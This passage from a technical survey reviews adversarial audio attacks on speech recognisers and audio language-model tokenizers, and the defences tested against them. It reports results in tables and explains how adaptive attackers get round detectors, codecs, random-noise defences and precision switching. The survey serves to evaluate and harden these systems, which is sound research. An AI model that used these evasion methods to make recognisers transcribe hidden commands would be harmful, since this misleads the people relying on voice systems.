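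When attackers did not know about the detector, it made no mistakes on Carlini and Wagner's attack or on Qin and colleagues' attacks, including the one optimised for rooms. It was right 92 per cent of the time on Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation, which garbles a sentence without replacing it. Rebuilding each recording took about 0.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with the 2.5 seconds DeepSpeech took to transcribe it.

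An adaptive attacker needs both transcripts to match the target phrase $\tau$:

$$\min_\delta\; c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\tau) + c_2\,\ell\big(g(x+\delta),\tau\big)$$

Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech with several transformations. One of them, linear predictive coding, models the throat and mouth as a filter and rebuilds speech by passing noise through it.

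| Transformation | Peak of perturbation relative to speech | Target phrase before transformation | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −45.3 dB | 100% | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 91% | 50% |
| Coarser sample values | −36.7 dB | 100% | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate and back | −32.7 dB | 100% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram and back | −29.4 dB | 34% | 95.5% |
| | −23.5 dB | 53% | 84% |
| | −15.1 dB | 100% | 50% |
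| Linear predictive coding | −29.4 dB | 43% | 86% |
| | −23.5 dB | 72% | 72.5% |
| | −16.7 dB | 100% | 50% |

Filtering gave almost no protection, whereas the mel method failed completely only when the perturbation's peak was about 30 times as high as without a defence. The detector was right 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for guessing, but this somewhat overstates the detector's success. At that level, two thirds of the altered recordings didn't produce the target phrase even before the transformation, so many of the attacks the detector caught had already failed.

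The detector does not change the transcripts of normal recordings, so its only drawback for normal speech is false alarms. If its 4.5 per cent error rate were the same for altered and normal recordings, it would reject about one normal command in 22.

### Noise in the mel bands

Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues also rebuilt the audio in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022), but used the transcript of the rebuilt version. Before rebuilding, they added random noise to the mel spectrogram, with more in the low bands, where computed perturbations had changed it most. MelGAN, a neural vocoder, then turned the spectrogram into audio for DeepSpeech2, which they had trained further on rebuilt speech.

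These are word error rates under untargeted attacks, where the stronger attack could make changes three times as large:

| Defence | Clean | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 57.1% | 87.9% |
| Noise added to the waveform | 15.7% | 30.0% | 70.6% |
| Rebuilding only | 14.8% | 63.0% | 84.2% |
| Rebuilding with mel noise | 16.0% | 31.0% | 52.4% |

Without the noise, rebuilding with MelGAN achieved little and made the weaker attack more damaging. An attacker can't predict the random noise but can average the gradient over several draws of it. Averaging over five draws raised the error rate under the stronger attack from 52.4 to 63.3 per cent, and averaging over more might raise it further.

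In a targeted test, the defence kept the attacker from getting the chosen sentence. The attack still disrupted the transcript, in which more than half of the words were wrong.

Another vocoder, WaveGAN, held the error rate under the stronger attack to 39.2 per cent with no added noise, but raised the rate on clean speech from 12.7 to 17.6 per cent. It takes random noise as one of its inputs, so averaging might weaken this defence too.

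### Removing what people cannot hear

Some attackers hide their changes below the threshold of hearing. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, deleted everything below that threshold before the recogniser could use it. With $S$ for the level of a spectrogram cell and $H$ for the hearing threshold there, the filter is

$$\text{keep the cell only if } S > H + m$$

The margin $m$ makes the filter stricter by also removing some sounds that people can hear. A second filter passes only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz. The team trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered speech.

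Ordinary Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.90 to 8.74 per cent on filtered recordings, so it had apparently been using inaudible sounds. The retrained version's error rate was 6.10 per cent with a margin of zero and 7.83 per cent with a margin of 14 decibels.

An attacker who knew the whole system tried to make 50 speech recordings produce "send secret financial report". The table counts a recording if any of four attempts with different step sizes worked, and gives the average SNR over short frames for the successes:

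| System | Successful attacks | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filter, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Filter, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

According to the paper's introduction, the defence forced attackers to add 24.33 decibels more noise on average. That figure compares the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi with the attack at a margin of 12 decibels, which succeeded on only two recordings, so the average depends on those two. The success counts are better evidence, and they show strong protection, at least for this target sentence. The defence worsened performance on clean speech by about two percentage points.

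At a margin of 6 decibels, 45 of 50 attacks on music succeeded, with an SNR of 16 decibels, higher than for speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute this to music's wide range of loudness and say that the clips sounded about as distorted as the speech. They also had 355 people rate the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong, and concluded that attacks on the filtered system were easy to tell from the originals.

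Making an attack audible doesn't necessarily stop it. Hidden voice commands were always loud enough to hear, and software often transcribes an upload before anyone listens to it.

### Noise and codecs before the recogniser

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the waveform, in the hope that it drowns the computed noise while the recogniser still understands the speech. Whisper copes well with random noise, so Olivier and Raj tried it on the base model under an untargeted attack:

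| Standard deviation of added noise | Clean | Attack at 40 dB SNR | Attack at 35 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The weaker noise prevented most of the errors, but it raised the error rate on clean speech from about one word in 30 to one in ten. That increase affects all users, including the many whom nobody attacks. The stronger noise gave worse results in every column. Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attacker averaged over the noise, so an adaptive attacker may do more damage than these figures show.

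Compression can also remove a perturbation. The neural codecs that Prescott and colleagues tested turn each moment of sound into a vector and replace it with the nearest entry in a learned list, or codebook. A second codebook then approximates the remaining error, a third approximates what is still left, and so on:

$$q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

With few codebooks, the codec loses part of the speech, and with many it keeps part of the attack. Prescott and colleagues first tested an unaware attacker, and then one who knew about the codec and could make the noise five times as strong. These are Whisper base's word error rates:

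| Compression | Unaware attacker, maximum amplitude 0.001 | Adaptive attacker, maximum amplitude 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% |

The adaptive attacker did less damage to all three neural codecs than the non-adaptive one, despite knowing more and being allowed more noise, which suggests that its attack was weak. A tiny change to the sound usually doesn't change which codebook entry is nearest, so the gradient through the codebook lookup is zero. The attacker used a common workaround, computing the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged, but this gradient is a poor guide to how the sound should be altered.

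Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of a single entry with a weighted average of all entries $e_j$:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert r - e_j\rVert^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(-\lVert r - e_i\rVert^2/\tau\right)}$$

This average has a useful gradient. The program lowers $\tau$ as it runs, so the average approaches the entry the real codec would choose, and the final test uses the real codec. The new attack caused many more errors at small and medium numbers of codebooks. Tests with the unaware attacker had suggested that a medium number gives the best protection, but that advantage largely disappeared under the new attack. The researchers did not tune the attack for each codec, so even these results may overstate the protection. An attacker can also alter the codec's vectors, as in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*.

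### Changing the model

A recogniser rounds numbers as it calculates, and a perturbation that only just works can depend on that rounding. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that switches at random between three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. It raises the word error rate on unaltered audio by at most about one percentage point for any model, and by almost nothing for Whisper.

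The protection is also modest. Given audio made with Carlini and Wagner's method, three versions of Whisper still output the exact target sentence 49 to 73 per cent of the time. The defence picks one of three formats at random, so even audio that works only in the format the attacker prepared for succeeds a third of the time. An adaptive attacker who optimised for all three formats together always succeeded.

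Pizarro and colleagues also detect attacks by comparing the transcripts from different formats, and combine this with DistriBlock, which flags recordings for which the recogniser's output is unusually uncertain. An adaptive attacker could get past the strongest combination, but only with far louder noise. For one recogniser, the signal-to-noise ratio over short frames fell from 18 decibels with the format comparison alone to −0.5 with the combination. The detector was no better than guessing against this attack, so a person would have to notice the noise.

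Adversarial training makes larger changes to the model. During training, a program repeatedly attacks the current version, and the model learns to transcribe the attacked audio correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, limited to size $\epsilon$, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the parameters $\theta$. Each training step requires a new attack, so the method takes a lot of compute for recognisers that learn from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech, but it worked well in the *TransferBreaker* tests.

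### Attacks under eight defences

Liao and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training and four ways of processing the input, all with Whisper small. The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks for four of their six attacks. The standard waveform attack takes many small steps along the gradient while keeping the total change under a fixed cap. The stronger waveform attack also uses gradients from nearby points, so the result depends less on one exact model.

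| Defence | Clean | Standard waveform attack | Stronger waveform attack | Muting sound | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, decoding trajectory | 5.7% | 8.1% | 30.9% | 6.1% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial training, dynamic margin | 5.9% | 9.6% | 34.5% | 5.9% | 70.6% |
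| Adversarial training, translation-invariant | 5.8% | 9.8% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 70.6% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

AudioPure adds noise to the sound and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean speech from noise. The PVP vote is presumably among transcripts from different number formats. WaveGuard cleans the audio here, so its error rates do not measure how many attacks it would detect.

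Adversarial training almost completely stopped the standard attack and the muting sound, and raised the error rate on clean audio by only about one percentage point. But the attacks did not account for any of the defences, because Liao and colleagues computed them all on the original Whisper small. Muting sounds are known to transfer badly between models, so one may stop working on a retrained model simply because the parameters have changed. The low-pass filter that Wong and Shen suggested against these sounds does nearly as well as retraining in the table, but filtering was the easiest of WaveGuard's transformations for an adaptive attacker to get around.

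The success of an attack prepared without knowledge of a defence is stronger evidence than its failure, because an attack adapted to the defence may still work. The feature-vocoder attack, which changes learned features and rebuilds the speech from them, caused an error rate of at least 57 per cent under every defence tested. An attacker who adapted it to a particular defence should do at least as well.

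On Chinese speech, the feature-vocoder attack kept the share of wrong characters above 65 per cent under every defence. Some of the other Chinese figures are hard to believe. With AudioPure, 27.7 per cent of characters were wrong on clean speech but only 6.0 per cent when the muting sound came first. An attack should not improve the transcript, so at least one of these two figures is probably a mistake.

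### Why small noise is a poor test

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both protect a region around each recording, which contains every waveform within a certain distance of it. For smoothing, there is even a mathematical guarantee. If a classifier gives the same answer for a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma z_p$$

can alter the majority answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Length means the square root of the sum of squared samples.

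Take ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second, with a root-mean-square level of 0.05. Its length is 20. Treat the whole transcript as one answer, and suppose that 99 per cent of noisy copies give the same one when $\sigma$ is 0.02:

| Change | Distance from the original recording |
|---|---|
| Largest change the guarantee covers | 0.05 |
| Computed noise at 40 dB SNR | 0.2 |
| Replacing the speech with silence | 20 |
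| Delaying the speech by half a second | about 28 |
| Replacing it with a different sentence, equally loud | about 28 |
| Turning the waveform upside down | 40 |

Under these assumptions, the guarantee doesn't cover even the quieter attack that Olivier and Raj tested, although smoothing prevented most of that attack's errors in practice.

Enlarging the protected region wouldn't protect a recogniser against all changes that people can't notice, because the distance between two waveforms is a poor measure of how different they sound. A region large enough to include a harmless delay would also include silence and entirely different sentences, and the recogniser can't give the same transcript for all of those.

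A vocoder rebuilds every sample and shifts the phases, so its output can sound almost the same as the original while lying far outside the range of waveform changes that the defence protects against. A muting sound placed before the speech also falls outside that range, because it delays everything after it. Training with small additive noise gives the model no examples of either change. A low error rate against such noise therefore doesn't show that the model resists other kinds of change, which need their own tests.

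### Hardening the tokenizer

Older defences did not fully stop the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which pushes a recording's representations away from those of the original speech. Under this attack and without a defence, VibeVoice-ASR had a word error rate of 103.9 per cent on a collection of English speech from many speakers. Rebuilding the audio from a mel spectrogram reduced the rate to 59.0 per cent. The better of two noise-removal programs reduced it to 37.8 per cent, and AudioPure reduced it to 21.6 per cent. AudioPure removed most of the effect of this waveform attack but hardly affected the feature-vocoder attack in tests by Liao and colleagues.

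Zhang and colleagues also proposed protecting the tokenizer, the trained network that encodes speech for a language model. They trained their version, ROSETok, on about 97,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added. They taught it to reconstruct the clean audio and match the Whisper encoder's representation of that audio. They then trained it further on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack.

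To test it, they connected each tokenizer to a small language model that had to work out the intent of a spoken command. The scores are out of 100, and higher is better:

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, noise training only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, with attacked recordings | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

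StableToken handled random noise best but lost most of its score under attack. ROSETok did much better under attack, even before training on attacked recordings. One likely reason is that it learned to match Whisper's representations of clean speech, and the attack is designed to disrupt four representations, including the one from Whisper's encoder. The final training step raised ROSETok's score under attack by another 15.5 points but lowered its score with random noise by 3.6 points.

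The team trained this final version on the same attack they used to test it, and the main tests include no attack computed on ROSETok itself. The defence improves results against that attack, but a perturbation designed for the new tokenizer, or one made with a vocoder, could give a very different result. The test also measures recognition of simple commands, which is easier than transcribing every word.

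### Products in use

The published tests of commercial recognisers measure the errors that remain, without showing which defences a company uses. Zhang and colleagues' attack gives these word error rates for two collections of speech from many speakers:

| Service | English, clean | English, attacked | Chinese, clean | Chinese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 1.9% | 71.7% | 1.6% | 19.2% |
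| Doubao | 3.0% | 29.9% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 1.9% | 49.5% | 3.0% | 60.1% |

Doubao had the lowest error rate under attack of the nine recognisers in the study, on these collections and on a third. It may have an undisclosed defence, it may have been trained on noisier speech, or its encoder may differ more from the four representations used to prepare the audio. GPT-4o-mini-transcribe was weak partly because it was sensitive to ordinary noise. Random noise alone raised its error rate on Chinese to 15.1 per cent.

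The attacker had no access to these services' internals and did not adapt the audio to any of them, so the figures are towards the low end of what an attacker can achieve. Doubao's 6.3 per cent does not show that it would withstand an attack designed for it.
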